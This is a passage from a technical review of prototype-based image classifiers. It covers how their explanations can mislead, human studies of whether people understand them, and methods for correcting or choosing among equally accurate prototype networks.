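Crafted noise also fools ordinary neural network classifiers, and they too learn accidental clues. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that both weaknesses were well known, but say that using them to test explanations is new. They call the paper a warning and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

The reply is largely right about accuracy. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings, then trained ordinary ResNet-50 networks on it. When the link between class and settings was strong, the networks' features became worse at identifying the original images and better at identifying images compressed in the same pattern. A weak link did no noticeable harm. Hoffmann and colleagues report no black-box baseline for either experiment, so their results can't show that prototypes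 make a network more fragile.

However, people use prototypes because the explanation is supposed to reveal when a network relies on the wrong thing. In a sense, it does so in the stomach attack, because it correctly shows where the network found its match, and anyone who knows birds can see that the match is absurd. The compression experiment is more worrying because the explanation looks sensible. It shows one head beside another with a high score, but much of that score depends on something the reader can't see.

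In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) conclude that networks of this kind are "partially interpretable" at best. A person can follow the last step, which turns similarity scores into a class, but the scores come from a black box. Both experiments support this description, since the points on ProtoPNet's score sheet still add up correctly.

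Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that the explanations of two later prototype networks, ProtoViT and PIP-Net, can also be made misleading. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes a similar problem in the features of two foundation models, OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which place some sparse images with no recognisable content close to a chosen target. These images are artificial, and similarity in these models is often a useful guide for natural photographs.

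The choice of backbone seems to affect how much invisible traces matter. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen networks and found that JPEG compression could change which images counted as most similar. Models trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive, while those trained on images alone, including DINOv2, were the least sensitive, probably because their training alters the images heavily. This is a point in favour of DINOv2 as a backbone for prototypes, although Ramos and colleagues compared whole images rather than patches.

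PIP-Net's alignment loss, which compares two altered versions of each patch, directly encourages the network to rate patches as similar when they look alike to a person. This can only be expected to work for the kinds of change used in training. The loss also does nothing directly to stop the network from rating patches as similar when they look different to a person.

A more general check is to change one property of a photograph at a time and see how far the similarity score falls. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) did this for hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. For one prototype, a green patch of a spotted catbird, the scores showed that the network was responding to the dotted pattern and that hue hardly mattered, although a person might expect the prototype to match green things.

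The same subtraction would have exposed the JPEG clue if compression had been included as a sixth property. But it adds a separate explanation step to a network whose main attraction was not needing one, and it only reveals clues that somebody thinks to test.

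## Testing explanations on people

A program can measure whether a prototype keeps landing on the same body part, but not whether people understand the comparison. Several groups have therefore tested explanations on people. Their studies measure three things: whether people think the matched patches look alike, whether they can tell what the network predicted, and whether they notice when the prediction is wrong. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another, since a person may follow every step of the explanation and still accept the wrong species.

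### HIVE and its critics

The best-known experiments come from Princeton University. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and most knew little about machine learning.

The study compared explanations from two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two kinds of heatmap. One heatmap came from the post-hoc method Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. The main comparison used CUB bird photographs with the species' names hidden. Few people can tell these species apart, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

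In the *agreement* task, a participant saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the *distinction* task, the participant saw explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions were too complicated to test on people. For ProtoPNet, they showed participants the pairs of matching patches but left out most technical details, including the scores and weights. Their ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps per prediction, so participants made only the last two decisions, which led to one of four species. Even with simplified explanations, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 minutes for Grad-CAM.

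Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili object to several of these choices in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023). HIVE tested only two prototype networks, on only one dataset. Participants gave ratings on fine scales, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each step means. The study used ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the heatmap does not cover, and it relied on species labels although participants did not know the birds. It also sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores that decide ProtoPNet's predictions.

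The objection about hidden scores is the most serious, because nobody can reproduce a weighted sum without the numbers. The objection about bird knowledge is weaker, since participants who knew the species could have ignored the explanations. The problem with rating scales does not affect the distinction task, where participants chose one of four options.

In their own experiments, Davoodi and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between two pictures or two pairs of pictures. They outlined the strongest part of each heatmap instead of drawing a rectangle. They tested six prototype networks and ACE, which collects recurring image segments but doesn't classify images. The photographs showed birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. Workers needed a perfect score on a qualification test, and two of every ten questions were attention checks.

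### Whether matched patches look alike

Davoodi and colleagues distinguished two ways a match can fail. The stored patch may not show a sensible feature, for example because it marks the background, or it may show one but the network matches it with a patch that shows something else.

For each problem, participants first had to choose the better of two options from different networks. In a repeat of the experiment with new pictures, people could also answer "both" or "none". The table gives the results across all three datasets. The "preferred" column comes from 1,156 comparisons and the last column from 1,984.

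| Method | Stored patch acceptable | Match preferred to another method's | Match acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 71.9% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 51.9% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 22.6% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 43.9% | 36.7% |

People accepted 95% of TesNet's stored patches but fewer than half of its matches. This is direct evidence of the semantic gap, obtained without crafted noise or hidden compression. The question format can't fully explain the low acceptance of matches, because the question about stored patches had a very similar format.

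The order of the networks in the last column is less reliable. When participants had to choose between TesNet's match and SPARROW's, they preferred TesNet's 80% of the time. When the same comparison included the extra options, they accepted 31% of TesNet's matches and 35% of SPARROW's.

ProtoTree's 89.6% also shows that a good-looking stored patch guarantees little about the prototype. A person who sees only the patch can't know that the prototype has very low purity and that its other matches show a mixture of body parts.

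Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the matches are poor because a network can classify a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right class's prototypes than to any others, even if the closest prototype looks quite different. In an extreme case, a TesNet with a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups was about 88% accurate, but its matches looked very unlike the prototypes.

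HIVE's ratings support the same conclusion. Participants rated how similar the matched patches were, and for ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's scores (0.06). Inconsistent ratings would also pull the correlation towards zero, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

For ProtoPNet, whose scores are not comparable between photographs, Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation in which a negative value would mean agreement. The correlation was −0.25 in one study (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), neither statistically significant. But these p-values are what correlations of that size over only ten items would give. A test that small could easily miss a moderate link, so the result for ProtoPNet is inconclusive.

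Looking at many randomly chosen photographs in which a prototype affected the prediction gives a fairer picture of it. *Tell me why* (2025), which builds a prototype network on a foundation model, describes a small study that did this with 50 images for each of 77 prototypes. One prototype showed a bird's breast in every image, and another showed people in 82% of its images. A third responded to text, such as a photographer's signature, which is the kind of hidden clue that explanations are supposed to expose.

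People and part labels can also disagree about whether a prototype is consistent. In *Personalized Interpretability*, 18 participants judged the ten PIP-Net bird prototypes that a program had flagged as the most mixed, and 91.7% of their judgments were "inconsistent". According to the paper, these prototypes had an average purity of 0.84. Purity only measures whether a prototype's image patches show the same body part, so a prototype that mixes red throats with black ones can get a perfect score.

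People don't always agree with one another either. When they sorted a prototype's patches into two concepts, participants gave the same answer 89% of the time for birds but only 50% for cats and dogs. The paper suggests some pet prototypes contained more than two concepts. A network that matches one person's idea of similarity may therefore not match another's.

### Showing why two patches match

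The 2020 test by Nauta and colleagues helps explain odd-looking matches by measuring which visual properties the network found similar. It alters one of five properties at a time and defines that property's importance as the resulting fall in the similarity score. The program compares the prototype with the same position in the original and altered photographs. To describe a prototype in general, it averages the importance over all training photographs, weighting each by its original similarity score. The weights reduce the influence of photographs that don't contain the part. Suppose that smoothing the texture lowers the score from 4 to 2 in one photograph, but leaves it at 0.5 in another where the part is absent. The ordinary average importance is 1, while the weighted average is (4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) / 4.5, or about 1.8.

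Nauta and colleagues set the strength of the five changes so that each moves the latent patches equally far on average. This makes the five numbers comparable, but a property to which the network is very sensitive gets a milder change. The numbers are therefore more useful for comparing two prototypes than for finding which property matters most to the network overall.

The method corrected some plausible misreadings. One prototype showed a bird's red, webbed feet. The method rated hue as its most important feature, and its best matches in other species were red feet, though a person might expect webbed ones. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but hue hardly mattered. It had learned the dark and light stripes around the eye, so it also matched black-eyed birds.

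Nauta and colleagues did not test the numbers on users, arguing that people's opinions can't show what a network uses. That is true, but a study could still have measured whether the numbers help people predict which patches will match.

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, a method that shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one, so a reader can look for what they have in common, such as a shade of blue. The method can modify many existing prototype networks, and the paper reports comparable accuracy. The comparison works best when the patches differ in everything else, because if they all show blue wings, the reader can't tell whether the colour or the wing matters.

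Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, separate colour from shape and texture inside the network, so that the explanation doesn't need a test afterwards. LucidPPN classifies a photograph as follows:

1. One branch receives a greyscale version of the photograph. For every class and body part, it gives each cell of a 28 by 28 grid a value between 0 and 1 for shape and texture.
2. The other branch receives the colour photograph, shrunk to the same grid. It processes every cell separately, so the only information it has about a cell is its colour.
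3. The network multiplies the two values in each cell and keeps the highest product for each body part.
4. It averages these products to get the class score.

If a head scores 0.9 for shape and texture together but 0.3 for colour, the product is 0.27, and a reader can see that the colour is wrong. The prototypes also follow the same order in every class, so the first might always be the head and the second the belly. Training sets this order using masks from another network that finds object parts without part labels. The reader can then compare the heads of two species, which ProtoPNet's ten unordered prototypes do not allow.

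LucidPPN doesn't fully separate visual features. It keeps shape and texture together, and its greyscale images contain brightness, so the branch meant to exclude colour can still distinguish a black cap from a white one. Even so, Pach and colleagues report that people identified the correct class more accurately with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's. They also found that colour is unimportant for recognising the car models in Stanford Cars, probably because most models come in several colours.

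### Whether people can predict the network

Davoodi and colleagues' final experiment produced the most favourable results for prototype networks. Participants saw a photograph with its ten highest-scoring prototypes. Each prototype came with the matching patch, its class number, and a confidence value relative to the best match. Participants then guessed which class the network had predicted. Across 607 explanations, they were right for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's predictions, 92.9% of TesNet's, 89.9% of Deformable ProtoPNet's and 85.4% of SPARROW's.

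Participants were right only 48.8% of the time for ProtoPool. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so participants saw three class numbers beside each one.

However, a participant could often have answered without looking at the pictures. If eight of the ten rows list class 17, 17 is a good guess. The experiment also left out every photograph for which the network's prediction would have changed if it had used only the ten prototypes. On CUB, only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39% with a hundred. The high percentages therefore show that people can follow the final sum when ten rows are enough, but not that they understand the comparisons behind it.

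In HIVE's distinction task, participants had neither the scores nor the class numbers, and they did much worse. They picked the correct species from four options 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree, compared with 45.6% for BagNet and 71.2% for Grad-CAM. The networks had classified all of these photographs correctly, so the correct species was also the network's prediction.

ProtoTree's low result is probably due to the difficulty of deciding whether a prototype was present in a photograph, rather than to the tree itself. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly when Kim and colleagues gave them a simple decision tree to practise on.

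Grad-CAM's lead over ProtoPNet counts against the claim that prototypes explain more than heatmaps. With 50 participants in each study, a gap of almost 17 points is unlikely to be chance. But this lead doesn't show that heatmaps help people identify the correct species. On photographs that the network had misclassified, participants with Grad-CAM identified the network's prediction 53.6% of the time and the true species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this test for the two prototype networks.

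In the largest of the recent studies of prototypes, with 120 participants, Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ, which learns its prototypes without class labels, with PIP-Net and with CFM, a method that finds visual concepts in a model trained on images and text. Participants saw the patches that best matched a prototype, then a new photograph with four marked regions. They chose the region that the prototype corresponded to, or "none of the above".

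Participants chose the network's region 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with CFM. Guessing would give at most 25%. On birds, DisParQ and PIP-Net scored almost the same, at 65.0% and 63.6%. Participants also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent overall, though on PartImageNet they gave all three methods similarly low ratings.

This is better evidence about the pictures than Davoodi and colleagues' final experiment, because participants had no class numbers to count. But the study used only 21 prototypes per method, seven from each dataset, and its statistical tests account for differences between participants but not for chance in which prototypes they saw. Participants also only had to locate a prototype, so the results can't show whether people understand how DisParQ uses prototypes to choose a class.

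Other recent studies test prototypes extracted from an ordinary classifier after training, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. In one of the two studies in *EPIC* (2025), participants saw explanations for the network's top two classes and had to say which class it had chosen. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures from an image generator as prototypes instead of patches from real images. Participants had to distinguish an explanation using the classes that the network responded to most strongly from one using random classes. On ImageNet, they were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for an earlier method, InfoDisent.

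A random class is usually easy to rule out, so 73% is not a high score for a choice between two options. The study also used only three ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was lower on CUB, where the alternatives look more alike, which makes CUB a harder test of the claims made about prototype networks.

### Whether people notice errors

HIVE's agreement task is the most direct test of whether an explanation helps someone catch a mistake. The table shows how often participants accepted the networks' predictions on CUB.

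| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

ProtoPNet did best by this measure, but its users still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and its users accept right and wrong predictions at the same rates as ProtoPNet's users did. The accepted predictions would be right 84.5% of the time, only slightly above 80%. About 70% of the rejected ones would also have been right.

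Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong, which they call confirmation bias. The data don't fully establish that explanations are the cause, because no group judged the predictions without one. Without species names, such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may tend to believe a computer's answer with or without an explanation.

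A second study in *EPIC* also looked at overconfidence. Its participants recognised correct predictions more often than chance on both ImageNet and CUB. That result alone is little evidence of whether they could recognise incorrect predictions, since a person who accepts every prediction would recognise all the correct ones.

Professionals might be better than online workers at spotting a bad explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn et al., 2025) tested this with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The model was a prototype network like ProtoPNet, but it predicted a number instead of a class.

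Seeing the model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had always used its estimates.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured *appropriate reliance*, which means following the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's and ignoring it when it is worse. It rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant change. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates did rise significantly, though only from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

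The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, and some of the others got worse. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

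With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also used a test meant for independent groups to compare average errors, although the same ten people took part in every stage. A paired test might have been more sensitive. The task was unfamiliar too, since the clinicians don't normally estimate age by eye. Still, the results give reason not to assume that explanations based on similar cases will help experts just because experts reason that way.

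A more encouraging result comes from outside image classification. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which two groups of 25 people tried to predict how an AI agent would behave in a car-racing game. Explanations that compared the current situation with typical ones helped people foresee the agent's failures, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, without raising their overall confidence. This is close to the ideal outcome, but it is much easier to recognise that a car has left the track than that a classifier has misidentified a sparrow's species.

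### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each HIVE study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the model with explanations. The table shows the average answers across all the studies, including those with heatmaps.

| Situation | Example | Extra accuracy required, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Identifying birds for science or education | 6.2 |
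| Medium risk | Recognising products at an automatic checkout | 8.2 |
| High risk | Understanding a scene for a self-driving car | 10.9 |

By this standard, ProtoPNet's usual loss of accuracy is acceptable. With a ResNet-34 backbone, it is 3.1 points less accurate than its black-box baseline on cropped birds, well within the 6.2 points. A single ProtoPNet is at least 10.8 points less accurate than the best model in the 2019 comparison on full images, and that gap would be too large.

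The answers may overstate how much accuracy people would really give up for explanations, because the question encourages them to name a number above zero and they lose nothing by accepting a hypothetical drop in accuracy. Participants also wanted explanations most where mistakes are most dangerous, even though they had just often failed to catch mistakes with them.

HIVE's results suggest that ProtoPNet's explanations don't make up for its lower accuracy on birds. At the acceptance rates HIVE measured for ProtoPNet, a user of a network with 80% accuracy would discard almost a third of the photographs and be right on 84.5% of the rest. A black-box network that was 6.2 points more accurate would be right on 86.2% of all the photographs. The result could differ for birdwatchers, who can judge a wing or a beak for themselves. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would test experts or the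 people who would actually use the system.

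## Correcting prototypes and choosing among equally accurate models

Someone who finds that a bird classifier has learned a prototype of leaves, or one that matches both heads and wings, can try to correct it. Correction is easier than in an ordinary network because a person can inspect, delete, forbid or split each prototype separately. The simplest corrections take seconds and change only the last layer, while the most laborious require an expert to draw on images before the network trains.

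### Deleting a prototype

The quickest correction is to set all of a prototype's weights in the last layer to zero, so that its similarity score no longer counts. But the network learned its other weights with that prototype in place, so removing it unbalances the class scores. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting an average of 81 of the 1,509 prototypes in a bird classifier lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. When the last layer was also refitted, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

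That refit only penalised the weights of deleted prototypes, so some deleted prototypes still influenced predictions. A stricter version fixes those weights at zero and refits the rest. Donnelly and colleagues write that this version kept its accuracy when they deleted up to 100 random prototypes, although one of their captions attributes this result to the version with the penalty.

Deleting a prototype does not change the backbone, so if the backbone has learned to recognise leaves, other prototypes can still respond to them. No new prototype replaces the deleted one. If the prototype mixes heads and wings, deletion also discards useful evidence.

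### Forbidding a patch

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) retrain the whole network to avoid what a person has rejected. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the training photographs that match it best (five in the bird experiments).
2. The person rejects any match that shows background. The program cuts out the matching region, runs it through the backbone and adds the result to a forbidden list, either for one class or for all of them. The person can also put good matches on a list to keep.
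3. The network trains further with ProtoPNet's usual loss and two extra terms.
4. The rounds end when the person finds nothing more to reject.

One extra term, the *forgetting loss*, is the highest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch forbidden for that class, averaged over the classes. The *remembering loss* is the lowest similarity between any prototype of a class and any patch on its list to keep, averaged over the classes and negated. Training therefore pushes prototypes away from forbidden patches and towards approved ones. Rejecting a single patch of leaves discourages prototypes from matching similar leaves in any photograph, and because the forgetting loss stays in place in later rounds, the network is less likely to relearn them.

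Bontempelli and colleagues first tested this on five CUB species. They added a coloured square to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each, and left the test photographs clean. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and classified the test photographs poorly. ProtoPDebug received one rejected example of each square and did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs.

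The final version of the paper (2023) adds an experiment with real backgrounds on five species for which the background misled the network most. In each round, ten people without special training judged whether patches showed any part of the bird. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. After they rejected prototypes of sky and branches, the network learned a prototype of the sea, which they rejected in the next round.

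These corrections raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the network finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The share of the prototypes' response that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. These gains are large, but they come from the species with the most room for improvement, and an earlier version of the paper reports a rise in F1 from 0.56 to just 0.62. In each of the five species, the two corrected prototypes have nearly identical shares of their response on the bird, so some of them may be near-duplicates.

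On chest X-rays, corrections by the researchers themselves raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If the score refers to the positive class, the corrected network was still a poor detector, because labeling every image positive would give a score of 0.51.

### Learning from ratings

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collect ratings from 1 to 5 instead of simple rejections. A rater first scores how much of the heatmap lies on the bird, then may add or subtract a point for how characteristic the highlighted part is.

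A separate *reward model* learns from these ratings which of two heatmaps people would prefer. Any two heatmaps with different ratings make one training example, so 100 ratings can provide up to 4,950 examples. The model ranked 90.1% of test comparisons correctly, and it can score prototypes that nobody has rated. The correction itself, called R3, has three steps:

1. *Reweighing* moves mediocre prototypes towards patches with high predicted ratings. For each prototype, it maximises the sum of r / (100 d² + 1) over the training photographs of its class, where r is the predicted rating and d² is the squared distance to the nearest patch.
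2. *Reselection* replaces duplicates and prototypes with very low ratings. The program tries random patches from the same class until one has a high enough predicted rating.
3. *Retraining* adjusts the whole network with ProtoPNet's original loss.

Reweighing can't fix a prototype that shows leaves, because its nearest patch in most photographs is also leaves, and those matches all have low ratings. Such prototypes have to be reselected. Reweighing and reselection alone lowered accuracy, since the backbone and last layer no longer suited the new prototypes. After retraining, Li and colleagues found the network more accurate than the original ProtoPNet, though some of that gain could come from the extra training. The retraining loss is also the same one that produced the bad prototypes, and it has no term for the ratings, so nothing in it directly prevents prototypes from returning to the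 background.

Elhadri and colleagues point out that ProtoPDebug and R3 both need prototypes that people can judge, and a prototype with two meanings is hard to accept or reject. They also warn that feedback can lower accuracy when the features a network has learned don't match human intuition, and that a malicious rater could corrupt the network.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

*Personalized Interpretability* introduces YoursProtoP, which splits a prototype with two meanings into two prototypes. YoursProtoP builds on PIP-Net, in which each prototype is one channel of the backbone's output.

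The user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into concept A, concept B or neither. The program copies the prototype's channel, then trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. PIP-Net's channels compete, so raising one tends to lower the other. The program also trains both channels to respond weakly to patches that belong to other prototypes. The rest of the backbone stays frozen, and afterwards the program refits only the two channels' weights in the last layer.

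For CUB, a program picked the ten prototypes whose patches formed the most dissimilar groups and split them. Their average purity (the share of best-matching patches that show the same body part) rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. PIP-Net's published purity with this backbone is 0.92, so the split prototypes were still slightly less pure than average.

In a separate test, users chose the two concepts themselves. They spent about six minutes on the bird prototypes and rated 88.3% of the split prototypes as more consistent than before. They may have been more generous because they were judging the results of their own sorting.

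Ten splits are also a weak test of whether splitting affects accuracy, because the network has hundreds of prototypes. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. The method separates only two meanings at a time, so a prototype with three would need more than one round.

### Training with a radiologist's marks

An expert can also mark the relevant parts of the training images in advance. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) did this for mammograms in *IAIA-BL* after an ordinary ProtoPNet had learned to rely on healthy tissue. Their network classifies the edge of a breast mass as clear, fuzzy or spiky, then uses only the scores for these three types to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

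A radiologist marked the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 training images. The others had only a box around the mass. An extra loss term penalises a prototype for responding outside the marked area in images of its own class, and for responding anywhere in images of other classes.

The table compares IAIA-BL with an ordinary ProtoPNet and a black-box baseline on the same VGG-16 backbone. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two rows show how much of the strongest 5% of the heatmap lies in the right place. The baseline's heatmaps come from Grad-CAM.

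| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUROC for malignancy | 0.84 | not given | 0.87 |
| Heatmap inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Heatmap inside the radiologist's marks | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL matched the baseline on the type of edge, even though Barnett and colleagues gave the baseline an advantage by choosing its best epoch on the test images. But the test set had only 78 images, and the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL runs from 0.905 to 0.996, so a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. On malignancy, IAIA-BL scored 0.03 lower than the baseline, which could use the whole image. Radiologists' estimates reached 0.91.

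Besides using the marks, IAIA-BL averages the nine highest of 196 similarity scores for each prototype, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the highest. In Barnett and colleagues' tuning experiments, a network with the same averaging but no loss term for the marks was among the most accurate, but its heatmaps fell on the mass less often. Doubling the weight of that term lowered accuracy. The marks therefore seem to have improved where the prototypes activate but done little for accuracy.

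Marking individual images can also be an inefficient way to remove a recurring fault. In Bontempelli and colleagues' test with coloured squares, IAIA-BL did worse with marks on every training photograph than ProtoPDebug did with three rejected patches.

### Defining the set of equally good networks

Apart from deletion, all these corrections require further training of the backbone or prototypes, so a user has to wait to see the result of each change. Donnelly and colleagues instead calculate in advance which networks are about equally good and let the user choose among them. These networks form a *Rashomon set*, defined as

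R(θ) = {w : L(w) ≤ θ},

where w is the list of all adjustable numbers in a network of a given design, L(w) is the network's loss on the training photographs, including a small penalty on large weights, and θ is the highest acceptable loss. In most of their experiments, θ is 1.1 times the lowest loss.

Nobody can calculate this set for a whole ProtoPNet, because w would include the backbone's millions of parameters. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one network, freeze its backbone and prototypes, and let only the last layer vary. They also set to zero every weight connecting a prototype to a class other than its own. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, this leaves 2,000 weights.

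Finding the best of these weights, w*, is a convex problem. Near w*, the loss is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the minimum. The weights with an approximate loss of at most θ form an ellipsoid centred on w*, which Donnelly and colleagues call Proto-RSet.

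The restriction to 2,000 weights also makes H small enough to store. It takes up 16 megabytes, compared with 640 gigabytes for all 400,000 weights of the original last layer. (Donnelly and colleagues give figures eight times as large, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.)

### Dropping or keeping a prototype

To drop a prototype, the program takes the slice of the ellipsoid in which that prototype's weight is zero. The slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can drop other prototypes the same way.

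This differs from simple deletion because the other weights can adjust. In an invented example, two wing prototypes both have a best weight of 1, the lowest loss is 1.0 and the limit is 1.1. The prototypes often respond to the same photographs, so H has 0.4 on its diagonal and 0.3 off it. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 1 raises the loss by ½ × 0.4, or 0.2, to 1.2, which is over the limit. If the second weight rises to 1.75, the loss is 1.0875, which is within the limit.

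If the off-diagonal entries were 0 instead of 0.3, the second prototype could not make up for removing the first. The slice would be empty, and the program would report that the first prototype can't be dropped.

To keep a prototype, the user sets a minimum for its weight. The program finds the weights with the lowest approximate loss that meet all the minimums, then checks whether that loss is within the limit. It applies the minimums after all deletions, because an ellipsoid cut off at a minimum weight is no longer an ellipsoid. If no weights satisfy the user, the program can add random patches from the training photographs as new prototypes and recalculate the set.

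Donnelly and colleagues say that the method guarantees performance on the training set, but it only keeps an approximation of the training loss below a limit. Accuracy on new photographs therefore still has to be measured.

### How fast and how accurate the edits are

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on CUB, Stanford Cars and Stanford Dogs, with six backbones each. Calculating the set always took less than 20 minutes, after 72 hours of GPU computing to tune and train the starting network. Removing a prototype took a few seconds at most. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly as they removed up to 100 random prototypes. In CUB, the bird dataset, that is only about 3 to 6% of the prototypes, because the networks had 8 to 16 per species.

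For a user study, they trained a network on CUB photographs, with coloured squares on the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and one colour per species. They asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that showed squares. They kept the results of 31 participants and excluded 20 who had found too few of these prototypes or deleted too many unrelated ones.

The table compares four ways of carrying out the 31 participants' deletions. Donnelly and colleagues measured accuracy on validation photographs without squares.

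| Method | Computing time | Average change in accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | almost none | −6.4 points | 2.9 |
| Deletion and refit with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points | 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points | 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points | 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. ProtoPDebug's large standard deviation means that some of its networks lost a lot of accuracy. ProtoPDebug was also less reliable at removing the prototypes that participants had marked for deletion. For one participant, 21 prototypes in the ProtoPDebug network still showed squares. Seven remained in the Proto-RSet network, and the participant had overlooked all of them.

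Proto-RSet's advantage over refitting is mainly speed. The two methods were almost equally accurate, and the study left out the stricter refit, which also keeps deleted prototypes at zero.

Removing prototypes that showed the squares did not make the Proto-RSet network more accurate on clean photographs. One reason is that editing the last layer can't repair a backbone that has learned from the squares. Another may be that participants deleted too many prototypes. They deleted 81 on average, although Donnelly and colleagues counted only 27 that clearly showed squares.

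Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, ten were duplicates or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program marked the tenth as required, and removing it anyway reduced accuracy to 57.9%. The researchers then added 25 random patches as new prototypes, which let them remove all ten, as well as nine new ones that showed mostly background. The final network had 27 prototypes and an accuracy of 70.4%.

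### Whether a readable network is likely

Rudin argued in 2019 that a large Rashomon set probably contains a model simple enough to understand. Proto-RSet always contains infinitely many networks because the weights can vary continuously, so their number isn't evidence that any of them is readable. The networks share one backbone and one set of prototypes, so they compute the same similarity scores. If a head prototype matches a stomach in one network, it does so in every network that uses that prototype. Choosing among the networks can shorten an explanation or remove leaves from it, but it can't narrow the semantic gap.

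Within those limits, the results favour Rudin's argument. Accuracy rarely depended on any one prototype, and the skin-lesion network was slightly more accurate with 12 prototypes than with 21. The tenth unwanted prototype is a counterexample, because no network in the original set could do without it. An acceptable network outside that set gave cleaner explanations, but they were longer because it needed 27 prototypes.

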